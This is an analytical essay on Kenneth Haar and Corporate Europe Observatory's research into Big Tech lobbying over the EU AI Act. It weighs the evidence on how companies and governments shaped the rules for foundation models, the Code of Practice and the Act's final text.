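# Kenneth Haar and Corporate Europe Observatory on Big Tech lobbying over the EU AI Act

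## Kenneth Haar, the Observatory and Haar's account of corporate power

Kenneth Haar is a Copenhagen-based researcher and campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that has investigated corporate lobbying of the European Union since 1997. He joined in 2008. The Observatory covers subjects from pesticides to banking, and since 2023 it has published several reports on how the largest technology companies ("Big Tech") lobbied over the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Haar's colleagues are credited with that research. Haar himself focuses on the broader question of why business has so much influence in Brussels. In the book *A Europe of Capital*, he argues that the EU's institutions seek advice from business and share many of its aims.

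### How the EU makes a law, and what the AI Act covers

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 member states' governments, each amend the draft and must then agree on one text. They often do so in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission takes part, officially as a neutral mediator. A company that wants to change a law can therefore lobby the Commission before a proposal exists, Parliament and the national governments while they amend it, and all of them again during the trilogue.

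The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. *Byte by byte*, the Observatory's November 2023 report on the negotiations, explained that the proposal sorted AI by risk. It banned some uses, put stricter duties on "high-risk systems" (those in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, education, policing and migration) and put few or no duties on the rest. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, fitted this scheme badly because a model that can write almost anything has no single use to classify. Negotiators began to speak of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which other people can adapt to many tasks. The final law calls roughly the same thing a general-purpose AI model. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024.

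### Haar's work, and who did the AI research

Haar's first project at the Observatory was about the Commission's expert groups, which advise it as it prepares new laws. In late 2008, as banks were failing, he suggested spending a few months on the financial lobby. The Observatory published the report jointly with two other organisations in 2009. It showed that people from the financial sector had dominated the groups that helped the Commission design its financial rules before the crash. A Commission official responded through a journalist, "If you want financial advice you don't ask a baker."

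After that he worked on the euro crisis, trade and COVID vaccine patents, according to a biography from the campaign network Attac. In 2018 he wrote a report on Airbnb's influence over the Commission. In an interview from about 2025 for the University of Birmingham's People, Power, Politics Podcast, he said he was spending most of his time on how business groups contribute to the Commission's deregulation plans. The Observatory gives his areas as economic and social justice and democracy, while another researcher, Bram Vranken, covers Big Tech.

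Camille Schyns wrote the first of the AI Act reports, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), and Vranken edited it with Kat Ainger. The web version of *Byte by byte* has no byline, but Vranken was the contact in the Observatory's press release, *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act*. He also presented the findings in an opinion piece, *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), and discussed them in an interview, The Citizens' *In A Byte* (2023). He later taught how to trace AI lobbying in *Exploring AI* (2024), a session at the Dataharvest conference.

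The Observatory did much of its later work with other groups. It shared the research on two European AI start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, with the German group LobbyControl and the French Observatoire des multinationales, and Corpwatchers' *Trojan horses* announced that work in 2024. The Observatory published its study of technical standards, *Bias baked in*, under its own name in January 2025, and *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) announced it. It worked with LobbyControl again on an April 2025 report about the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which Euronews (2025) covered. The two groups also produced a January 2026 analysis of plans to loosen the Act, which the Business and Human Rights Centre (2026) reposted.

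### Methods and money

Most of the Observatory's evidence comes from records disclosed under EU transparency rules. Anyone living in the EU can ask its institutions for documents. Haar has filed dozens of requests since 2011, on subjects including bank rescues, vaccine patents and short-term rentals, and has often received only part of what he asked for. For *Byte by byte*, the Observatory obtained minutes of a meeting between the Commission and Microsoft and, from the Swedish government, position papers that companies had sent to member states. Document requests do not cover individual members of Parliament, so what lobbyists tell them mostly stays unknown.

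For Parliament, the researchers counted meetings instead. In October 2023 they used data on 51,846 meetings, which the website Parltrack had scraped from members' public declarations. They marked a meeting as about AI if its title or "related" field mentioned the subject in any language. They then sorted the lobbyists into industry, trade associations, civil society, academia and public bodies, and left the category blank where they could find no public information. The method is easy to check, but it will miss any meeting that a member failed to declare or described vaguely, and it can't show what anyone said.

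The Observatory takes its figures for lobbying budgets from the Transparency Register, where lobbying organisations declare their own spending, staff and interests. A recent count by the Observatory and LobbyControl covered every company and trade association that declared at least €1 million a year, according to *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Observatory also solicits leaks through Lobbyleaks, an encrypted mailbox for tips about Big Tech that it opened in 2023 with members of Parliament from several parties. Its *Annual Review 2023* (2024) describes Lobbyleaks and the Observatory's complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. After one such complaint, the Commission ended a contract with the consultancy RBB Economics over conflicts of interest.

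Haar openly calls the Observatory a campaigning organisation whose mission is to roll back the influence of big business. It refuses money from corporations and EU institutions and is funded mainly by grants from foundations. In *Who we are*, it reported €980,178 in secured grants for 2023. The funders it lists for 2024 include the Adessium Foundation (€149,000), George Soros's Open Society Initiative for Europe (€129,570) and Reset (€70,167), whose stated goal is to stop Big Tech from profiting off public harm. So at least one funder wants the policies that the AI research supports. That is a reason to examine the reports' framing more closely, but it has little bearing on whether Microsoft's position papers are genuine.

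### The competition state

Haar's book appeared in Danish in 2022. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a foundation affiliated with the German party Die Linke, published a revised English edition in 2024. Haar begins with the size of the lobby, which grew from an estimated 15,000 people when he joined the Observatory to 25,000 to 30,000 by the end of 2023, most of them working for large companies in one form or another. He thinks this explains only part of the companies' power. A lobbyist who approaches a politician is usually reacting to an existing text, and Haar is more interested in what happened before anyone wrote it.

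The Commission often asked industry for help because it has to write rules for markets that companies understand better than it does. Haar concedes that the remark about the baker has some logic, but he objects that the adviser has a stake in the rules. A big bank knows a lot about banking, but it will not recommend tight rules that cut into its own profits. A trade union or consumer group that gets one seat on a panel of bankers finds that the agenda already suits the bankers.

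Haar also tells a story about how officials see their jobs. After his Airbnb report accused the Commission of siding with the company against cities that wanted to limit holiday lets, someone in the internal market department invited him for coffee. They told him he had to understand that their office existed to give companies the best possible conditions to operate in the EU. This is a single remark by an unnamed official, and only Haar has reported it in print. But if it is typical, lobbyists would have little need to persuade officials there.

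Haar traces this outlook to the early 1990s, when the European Roundtable of Industrialists, a club of the heads of some of Europe's largest companies, discussed with the Commission what the new Union should be for. The companies wanted one deeply integrated market in which European firms could grow large enough to compete worldwide. Haar compares a 1993 Roundtable report with what the EU later did and finds that few of the Roundtable's wishes went unmet. He calls the result a "competition state", a term academics have used since the 1980s, meaning a state whose main objective is to give business the best possible conditions for competing globally. Such a state can still protect workers, consumers and the environment, but in Haar's account those aims give way when they conflict with competitiveness.

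The EU's procedures sustain this arrangement. Because new laws start with the Commission, a lobby group with a good working relationship there can shape a law before Parliament sees it. Under its Better Regulation agenda, the Commission also weighs the burden on companies at an early stage, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board can reject a draft over that burden. Haar calls this "bureaucratisation", meaning that political choices turn into administrative exercises. He concludes that unions and environmental groups would waste their effort by hiring more lobbyists, since they would still lack the access, and that they do better when they stir up public debate.

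The historical part of the argument is the hardest to assess. A match between what the Roundtable asked for and what the EU did shows that the two agreed, but does not show that one steered the other. Haar writes that business leaders gained their influence because their view of the EU's long-term goals matched that of the political elite. Governments that already wanted a single market might have built much the same one without them. The Observatory's preferred phrase, "corporate capture", implies that companies took control of decisions that would otherwise have gone differently. Showing this requires cases in which officials changed course after lobbying. Haar does call it a gross oversimplification to think that big business dictates everything the EU does. His example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which passed despite the Commission's long-standing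 reluctance.

The same theory explains why he spends little time on bribery. In the Qatargate scandal, which broke in December 2022, Belgian police found suitcases of cash and traced them to efforts by Qatar and Morocco to buy influence in the European Parliament. Haar told the People, Power, Politics Podcast that corruption is serious but is not the Observatory's main concern, because corporate lobby groups can so often exert undue influence without any money changing hands. A seat on an expert group, for example, is legal, and anti-corruption rules don't cover it. He also said that a promise to make all members of Parliament register their meetings with lobbyists had faded away within months. This is hard to reconcile with the Observatory's own review of 2023, which lists a requirement that all members disclose such meetings among the reforms that did make progress.

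### American platforms and European rivals

The EU has been the most visible opponent of the world's largest companies, which is an obvious difficulty for Haar. It fined Google €8.2 billion between 2010 and 2020, and in 2022 it passed the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the biggest online platforms. Haar gives a chapter of the book to this campaign and argues that it serves European companies more than European citizens.

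He points out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $18.5 billion in a single quarter of 2021, so that the fines, spread over a decade, were a manageable cost. He also shows how rarely the Commission objects to size as such: of 8,367 mergers it reviewed between 1990 and 2021, it rejected 30. (The refusal rate makes merger control look weaker than it is, because the Commission can also approve a deal on conditions, as it did when Fiat Chrysler joined Peugeot Citroën.)

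The Digital Markets Act is his best evidence. It requires very large platforms to let other businesses use their services on fair terms, share the data those businesses generate and stop favouring their own products. Parliament wanted to add a ban on using personal data to target advertising at individuals, which would have protected users directly, but neither the Commission nor the Council supported the ban and it failed. Two commissioners quarrelled publicly over the law. Thierry Breton, who joined the Commission straight from running the French IT company Atos, wanted to break up the largest platforms, while Margrethe Vestager, who ran competition policy, preferred fines and won. Haar thinks the quarrel mattered less than it seemed, since both wanted European technology companies to grow.

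Haar contrasts this with Germany, where the competition authority found that Facebook abused its dominance by collecting people's data without their consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Facebook in July 2023, and Haar expects that case to have more effect than the new law.

The argument works well for competition policy, where the Commission's stated purpose is to give other companies room to compete. It is less complete as an account of EU technology law because Haar says very little about the Digital Services Act, the companion law on online content, which concerns users more directly.

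The chapter discusses artificial intelligence only as an industry in which Europe hopes to lead. In Haar's reading of a 2021 interview, Vestager wanted Europe to accept the American lead in areas such as social media and concentrate on a second round of competition that includes supercomputers and AI. If Haar is right about the EU's priorities, governments with a promising AI company at home would probably favour lighter rules for it. According to *Byte by byte*, France did so in 2023, with Mistral AI in mind.

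### What Haar says about AI lobbying

Haar's most direct comments on AI are in the podcast. He says technology companies want as much leeway as they can get, and above all want to stop authorities from regulating in ways that would cut their profits or damage their business models. They had the same aim a couple of years earlier, when the fight was over competition policy, but "at the moment, AI is the big deal". They mostly use the same methods as any other lobby, visiting members of Parliament and keeping a close relationship with the Commission, but they also go to court a good deal.

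Haar says a data-privacy activist is in a very different position. In some recent and important consultations, he says, the Commission typically let in everyone who represented a big technology company and left out groups that had defended digital rights for years. He says the Commission used to give practical reasons, such as a limit on how many organisations it could deal with, or point to the few civil society groups it had consulted. Now, he says, it claims that digital-rights groups aren't directly affected by the rules, so their expertise doesn't count. This is a serious charge, because people whose data a company processes are plainly affected by rules on data. But Haar doesn't name a consultation or an excluded group, or discuss any particular article of the AI Act. The detailed evidence has to come from his colleagues' reports.

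Haar's main remedy is for the EU institutions to reduce their contact with corporate lobbyists, which the Observatory has tried to persuade them to do for some years. In the book, his model is a World Health Organisation convention that obliges public authorities to keep contact with tobacco lobbyists to a minimum. He would also give the European and national parliaments more control over the Commission. His other proposed reforms go well beyond lobbying and include a protocol that places social rights above market freedoms, a right for member states to adopt stricter rules than the common ones, and an end to EU-imposed austerity. All of them require changes to the EU treaties, which all 27 governments would have to support. Haar admits that such proposals could create false optimism and suggests treating them as "strategic benchmarks".

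The case for talking to the companies is stronger for AI than it was for tobacco. Health ministries can learn what cigarettes do without asking the manufacturers, but much of what a regulator needs to know about a large AI model, such as the data that went into it and the tests it failed, is known only to the company that built it. Rules written without that information may be impossible to follow or may miss the danger. A Stanford study that the Observatory cites in *Byte by byte* found that developers rarely disclose adequate information about their models' data, computing power and deployment. That finding supports talking to the companies, but it also supports requiring them by law to disclose the information, which would give officials the facts without involving the companies in drafting the rules. Haar objects mainly to their involvement in drafting.

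Competitiveness is harder for him to dismiss because it serves public interests. Jobs and tax revenue depend on companies that can sell their products, and a Europe that buys all its AI from America has less say over how that AI works. Haar replies in the podcast that the Commission has no clear definition of competitiveness and takes an industry's word that a tax or a ban would do harm. He thinks the business groups' claims about Europe's economy are false but doesn't explain why.

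The usual way to test such a claim is an impact assessment, a study of a proposal's likely effects. In the book, Haar treats the Commission's procedures for vetting new laws as an obstacle to regulation, but in the podcast he complains that the Commission now skips impact assessments when it wants to weaken laws quickly. The two complaints are compatible if he objects to the Commission requiring evidence for new protections but not for cuts to existing ones.

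## The 2023 dispute over rules for foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal put no special duties on models like the one behind ChatGPT, and the companies building such models wanted to keep it that way. Schyns described the first round of lobbying in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (February 2023). American technology companies had argued that any duties should fall on the businesses that turn a general model into a product, and both Parliament and the Council had postponed the difficult questions. *Byte by byte* covers what happened once Parliament began to consider them.

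### Parliament's rules and the companies' response

In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year. By June Parliament had settled on a milder position, under which foundation models would not count as high-risk by default. Instead, a new Article 28b would make their providers account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that it was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

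The Observatory attributes the retreat from the March proposal to lobbying. The order of events is consistent with this, but some members had objections of their own. Axel Voss, a conservative, complained that the proposal would label many harmless activities high-risk. He had a point, since people also use the tool for harmless tasks such as writing birthday speeches.

The Parltrack records show that Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and 12 October 2023. Two-thirds of these (185) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022, and about one in ten were with civil society groups. After Parliament fixed its position in June, the lobbyists turned to the Commission. Its senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, by the Observatory's count: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google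 alone had ten. The next March, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share for the whole year at 78%, but did not explain why this was lower than the 86% it had reported in November.

### The papers sent to governments

The documents Sweden released are more informative than the counts because they show what the companies wanted. Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the four-column format that the trilogue negotiators used. Three columns held the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions. The fourth, where the negotiators would have entered their draft agreement, held "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of provisions. A sympathetic official could have copied Meta's wording into the draft agreement, and few rights groups have the staff to produce a similar table.

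Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, which it thought would cover too many low-risk models. But Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not placed on the market. The US government made a similar request in August 2023, suggesting that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta thought the AI Act was the wrong place to deal with copyright. Microsoft wanted the transparency duties to cover only images, audio and video, and Google wanted them to cover only deepfakes. Both proposals would have excluded text written by chatbots. Microsoft wanted to report on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact, and Google and Meta also objected to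 the environmental duty.

The Observatory found a paper dated 13 October 2023 in which Microsoft urged negotiators to focus "only on the most capable category of models". The negotiators were by then privately discussing a tiered system that would reserve the heaviest duties, including regular outside audits, for "very capable" foundation models. The press reported this on 17 October, four days after the date on Microsoft's paper. The Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks.

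That is plausible, since dozens of officials in the national governments knew what was under discussion. But the wording alone doesn't prove it. Google had written in early September that the law should cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses, so the idea was circulating before the negotiators' plan leaked. The two companies also disagreed on what to do about it. A few days after Microsoft's paper, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models altogether, arguing that it was like regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it.

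### How France, Germany and Italy came to oppose binding rules

The most damaging opposition to Parliament's text came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under the proposal, developers would publish model cards describing what a model can do and its limits, and a governance body could check them. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance.

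Two start-ups had argued for much the same thing. One was Mistral AI, which was founded in Paris in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within about four weeks. Its best-known lobbyist was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. While in office, O had said "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from America's. As an adviser to Mistral, he wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. According to the March 2024 follow-up, France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues, and French senators criticised his position as a conflict of interest.

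The German company Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, at least one of them with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. In lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. Germany later took that position. Microsoft had already argued for it in a meeting with the Commission in March, as had OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.

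The governments had a serious argument. They argued in their paper that risk depends on how an AI system is used, which is also the basis for the rest of the AI Act. The same model can draft a menu or screen job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. They also objected to putting "un-tested norms" into a law that would be slow to change. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Compliance also costs a company of about 20 people far more, relative to its size, than it costs Google. If the rules drove such companies out, Europe would depend on American models regardless of its law.

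Many of Europe's established companies agreed. O had helped to organise an open letter to EU lawmakers, and *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) lists Siemens, Carrefour, Renault and Airbus among the companies whose executives signed it. The signatories warned that high compliance costs and liability risks would push innovative companies and investors out of Europe. Carrefour and Renault mainly buy AI, so they weren't simply protecting their own AI products.

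One good reply is that a hospital or recruitment agency that builds on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or correct a bias in it, so a law that regulates only the use puts the duty on someone who may be unable to carry it out. Another is that the tiered plan already largely spared small companies. The think tank The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The three governments still opposed binding rules. Their own alternative was open to small providers as well as large ones and would bind those that signed up, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

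In December, an article on the legal affairs site Verfassungsblog (2023) criticized the joint paper more harshly, calling it regulation-washing because nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. The article also said the governments had acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

The March 2024 follow-up argued that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". Its best evidence is a remark by Stanislas Polu, founder of another French AI company, Dust. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron that Mistral also attended, Polu wrote that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. This is a first-hand account of influence, but Polu didn't say that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

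The follow-up also contains evidence that Germany's economy ministry had its own reason, apart from any lobbying, to court a German AI company. In April 2023, before any of the Aleph Alpha meetings counted in the follow-up, the ministry recommended in an internal memo that it make itself "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The deal embarrassed people who had defended Mistral as Europe's route to independence. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing it during the negotiations. He also reported that many people involved had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to look into it. The timing looks suspicious, but a start-up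 short of computing power had good reason to seek such a deal anyway. Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha seems to have replied publicly to the follow-up.

### Access and influence

In December 2023, as the final talks resumed, the Observatory made its boldest claim in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, writing that the three governments' turnaround "is the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". The meeting counts can't establish that. An official who already opposes strict rules may invite companies to help design loose ones, and the register will look the same as if the companies had changed the official's mind. Companies also ask for more meetings when they are losing. In Parliament, the busiest month for meetings was the one in which its negotiators proposed the toughest rules.

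Access does seem to help. In *Does Access Mean Success?*, Logeart (2024) compared the draft and adopted versions of 482 Commission regulations to see which commenters got the changes they requested. Among similar comments on the same regulation, those from organisations that had met senior Commission officials were 25% more likely to succeed. Logeart also used the change of Commission in 2019 to study why, and found signs that current political connections mattered more than the information an organisation supplied. The result is still a correlation, though a carefully controlled one, and it comes from technical regulations that the Commission adopts without a vote in Parliament or the Council.

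*Interest Group Success in the European Union* examined 70 laws proposed between 2008 and 2010 and found that, across more than 1,000 organisations, business did worse overall than citizen groups. Business could protect its interests where few groups were fighting over a law or where Parliament's role was restricted. Neither condition held for the AI Act, which many groups fought over and which needed the approval of both Parliament and the Council, so those findings suggest the companies should have struggled. They may have done better because national governments took up their case, which a count of meetings in Brussels would largely miss.

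There is still little research on the AI Act itself. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith carried out the first systematic study of what companies, campaigners and other groups wanted from it, but their findings don't establish whether those groups influenced the Act. Two student theses come closer to answering that question.

Padeiro (2024), in *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, interviewed seven officials who worked on the law in the Council. They described position papers as the companies' main tool. Some found the papers valuable because their governments lacked technical expertise, while others saw them as advocacy "disguised as information". One complained that Google's staff had called repeatedly, sometimes on a private number. Several said the companies had softened or delayed the rules on general-purpose AI without getting everything they wanted. The officials disagreed about whether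 lobbying or the difficulty of the subject had slowed the law down. Padeiro assumed from the start that lobbying had influence, so the officials' specific accounts are better evidence than the thesis's general conclusion. Officials may also be reluctant to admit that a lobbyist changed their minds.

Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, reconstructed the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023. In Wang's account, EU lawmakers resisted the multinationals until mid-2023 and gave way only after European start-ups joined in. The start-ups had better access to their own governments, seemed more credible and could appeal to the wish for European technology. This fits the Observatory's March 2024 account much better than its December claim about Big Tech, and it also fits Haar's theory of the competition state. Political scientists know little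 about such cases because, as *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) points out, studies of lobbying usually cover only the issues on which a group actively lobbied.

### The companies' demands and the final law

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. *Byte by byte*, subtitled *How Big Tech undermined the AI Act*, had come out two weeks earlier, before the law was finished. The adopted text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, allows a fairer test of the report's verdict.

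The companies lost on copyright. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders who opt out of having their work used. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used in training. Google had called a similar requirement unnecessary.

They also lost on transparency. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the duties on AI-generated content cover text as well as images, audio and video, and that separate duties apply to systems that deal directly with people.

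They got about half of what they wanted on the environment. Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, a German regulator's guide, says that providers must record a model's energy consumption in its technical documentation, and may estimate it from the computing resources used if it is unknown. Providers give this documentation to the authorities on request and need not publish it. The wider duty to report environmental impact is gone. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission was still consulting in 2026 on how to measure the energy.

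The companies clearly won on outside evaluation. The Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires their providers to evaluate them, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But it lets providers do the evaluation themselves, without independent experts. Microsoft also got much of the exemption it wanted for models not on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

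The companies also won most of the argument over high-risk systems. Under the Commission's original proposal, any system in a listed area was automatically high-risk. Uber had complained about this rule for employment systems, and Snap for biometric categorisation. Article 6 of the final text lets a provider decide that its system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Parliament's lawyers had warned that an earlier version of this exemption gave companies too much discretion. As safeguards, the provider must write down its reasoning and register the system, and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Microsoft had wanted to show its assessment to the authorities only if they asked.

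Parliament's most important loss was the general duty in Article 28b of its text, which would have made every provider of a foundation model answer for foreseeable risks. The final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. The Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold of computing power that triggers those duties. More models were likely to cross it as developers trained larger ones, and the European Commission can add others based on criteria such as their capabilities or number of users.

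Whether lobbying "undermined" the Act depends on which earlier text it is compared with. The final text is weaker than Parliament's version but stricter than the 2021 proposal, which had no rules for foundation models. It is also stricter than the joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, which asked for self-regulation. The Act instead imposes legal duties, which providers can show they meet by following a code of practice. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis of Aleph Alpha credited "significant improvements on the finish line". The Observatory quotes both remarks as signs of victory. Andrulis's remark does suggest that late changes favoured Aleph Alpha, but a company can also be content with a law because it works.

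### Did talk of existential risk help the companies?

Near the end of *Byte by byte*, the Observatory argues that Big Tech benefited from the focus on existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity. This focus gave executives a reason to meet political leaders and let them look responsible by making voluntary commitments about a distant future. It also drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as false accusations of benefit fraud.

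This argument has some merit, since a company that warns of catastrophic danger presents itself as one of the few that understand it. In *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, Ruschemeier (2026) observes that the large technology companies warn of AI's disruptive potential while driving its development, but argues that they gain their influence mainly by producing so much of the research that regulators rely on. Microsoft's request that the rules cover only the most capable models also shows how concern about those models could be used to exempt all others.

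But the Observatory cites no document in which a company used existential risk to weaken a provision, and Google wanted to remove the tier for advanced models, the part of the plan that fears of existential risk best support. People who took the danger seriously were often on the Observatory's side. In late 2023 the Observatory and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for warning about catastrophic risk from AI, both signed an appeal that the campaign group Avaaz published as *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. The signatories asked negotiators not to accept voluntary codes as sufficient regulation of general-purpose AI, and to keep mandatory fundamental rights assessments for high-risk uses, a demand that concerned present harms.

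The law's reasoning also combines the two concerns. Recital 110 of the Act, which explains systemic risk, lists major accidents and a model's level of autonomy alongside discriminatory content and damage to democratic processes. Systemic risk is the basis for the Act's strictest binding duties on models. The Observatory itself complains in *Byte by byte* that the Commission's expert group did not take the philosopher Thomas Metzinger seriously when he proposed a red line against AI that people can no longer understand or control.

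## The Code of Practice and technical standards

The AI Act states many of its duties in general terms. Under Article 9, for example, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce the risks to people's health, safety and rights until the remaining risks are "acceptable", but lawmakers did not specify how much risk is acceptable. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess "systemic risks", but the Act does not list the tests they should run.

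Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice supply the details of the Act's requirements. The standards cover high-risk systems, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The Code covers general-purpose models and, as Torchio and Goodger (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, is meant for use while outside bodies develop technical standards. Companies that had lobbied over the Act therefore had good reason to keep lobbying after it passed.

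### Who drafted the Code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of Parliament Marietje Schaake. About 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and working groups. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, then delivered the final text in July, two months late.

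Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published the report *Coded for Privileged Access* in April 2025, between the third draft of the Code of Practice and the final text. The report draws on interviews with participants, several of them anonymous, and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments.

The two groups objected first to how the meetings were organised. Companies that build general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Of the companies reportedly invited, 15 were American, nearly half the total. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform and vote on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves and reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop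 only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, officials were saying that only minor changes were possible.

Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. His claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with workshops that only model providers could attend. The Commission had a better defence in the Act, which lets it invite providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Commission had included civil society though it was not required to.

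Google complained of the opposite, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by headcount. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, made the more serious allegation that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version near the end of the drafting.

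The Observatory and LobbyControl also looked into the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. The second firm, Intellera, was owned by Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third, the think tank CEPS, had all three companies among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants mostly prepared meetings, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This could matter a good deal because hundreds of organisations were commenting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Kroet (2025) in *Conflicted consultants influencing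 EU's AI Code*.

### From the second draft to the final text

Meta wrote in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU. Its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft also argued that the requirements went beyond the Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

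The clearest example of a company request appearing in the text concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a systemic risk, which providers had to assess, rather than an additional risk, which they could merely consider. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for it to be moved to the additional risks, and the drafters moved it in the third draft. This is much better evidence than a count of meetings because anyone can compare the request with the result. The identical wording also suggests that the two rivals coordinated, perhaps through a trade association.

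The companies also had a legal argument. In the third draft, providers had to check for such risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Both conditions, however, echo the Act's definition of systemic risk. A simple hiring tool can discriminate too, so the drafters could reasonably doubt that discrimination was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the Act's recital on systemic risk mentions discrimination, so keeping it on the compulsory list would hardly have been overreach.

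A participant from a nonprofit said copyright provoked even more resistance. The second draft required "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. Google and Microsoft said this would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft instead required "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

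The final text kept some of these concessions and reversed others. It names four systemic risks that every provider of a top-tier model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, although providers must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights. The final text also dropped the measure on other people's datasets. But its requirements on copyright infringement are firmer than the third draft's, because signatories must forbid infringing uses in their terms and build safeguards against infringing output.

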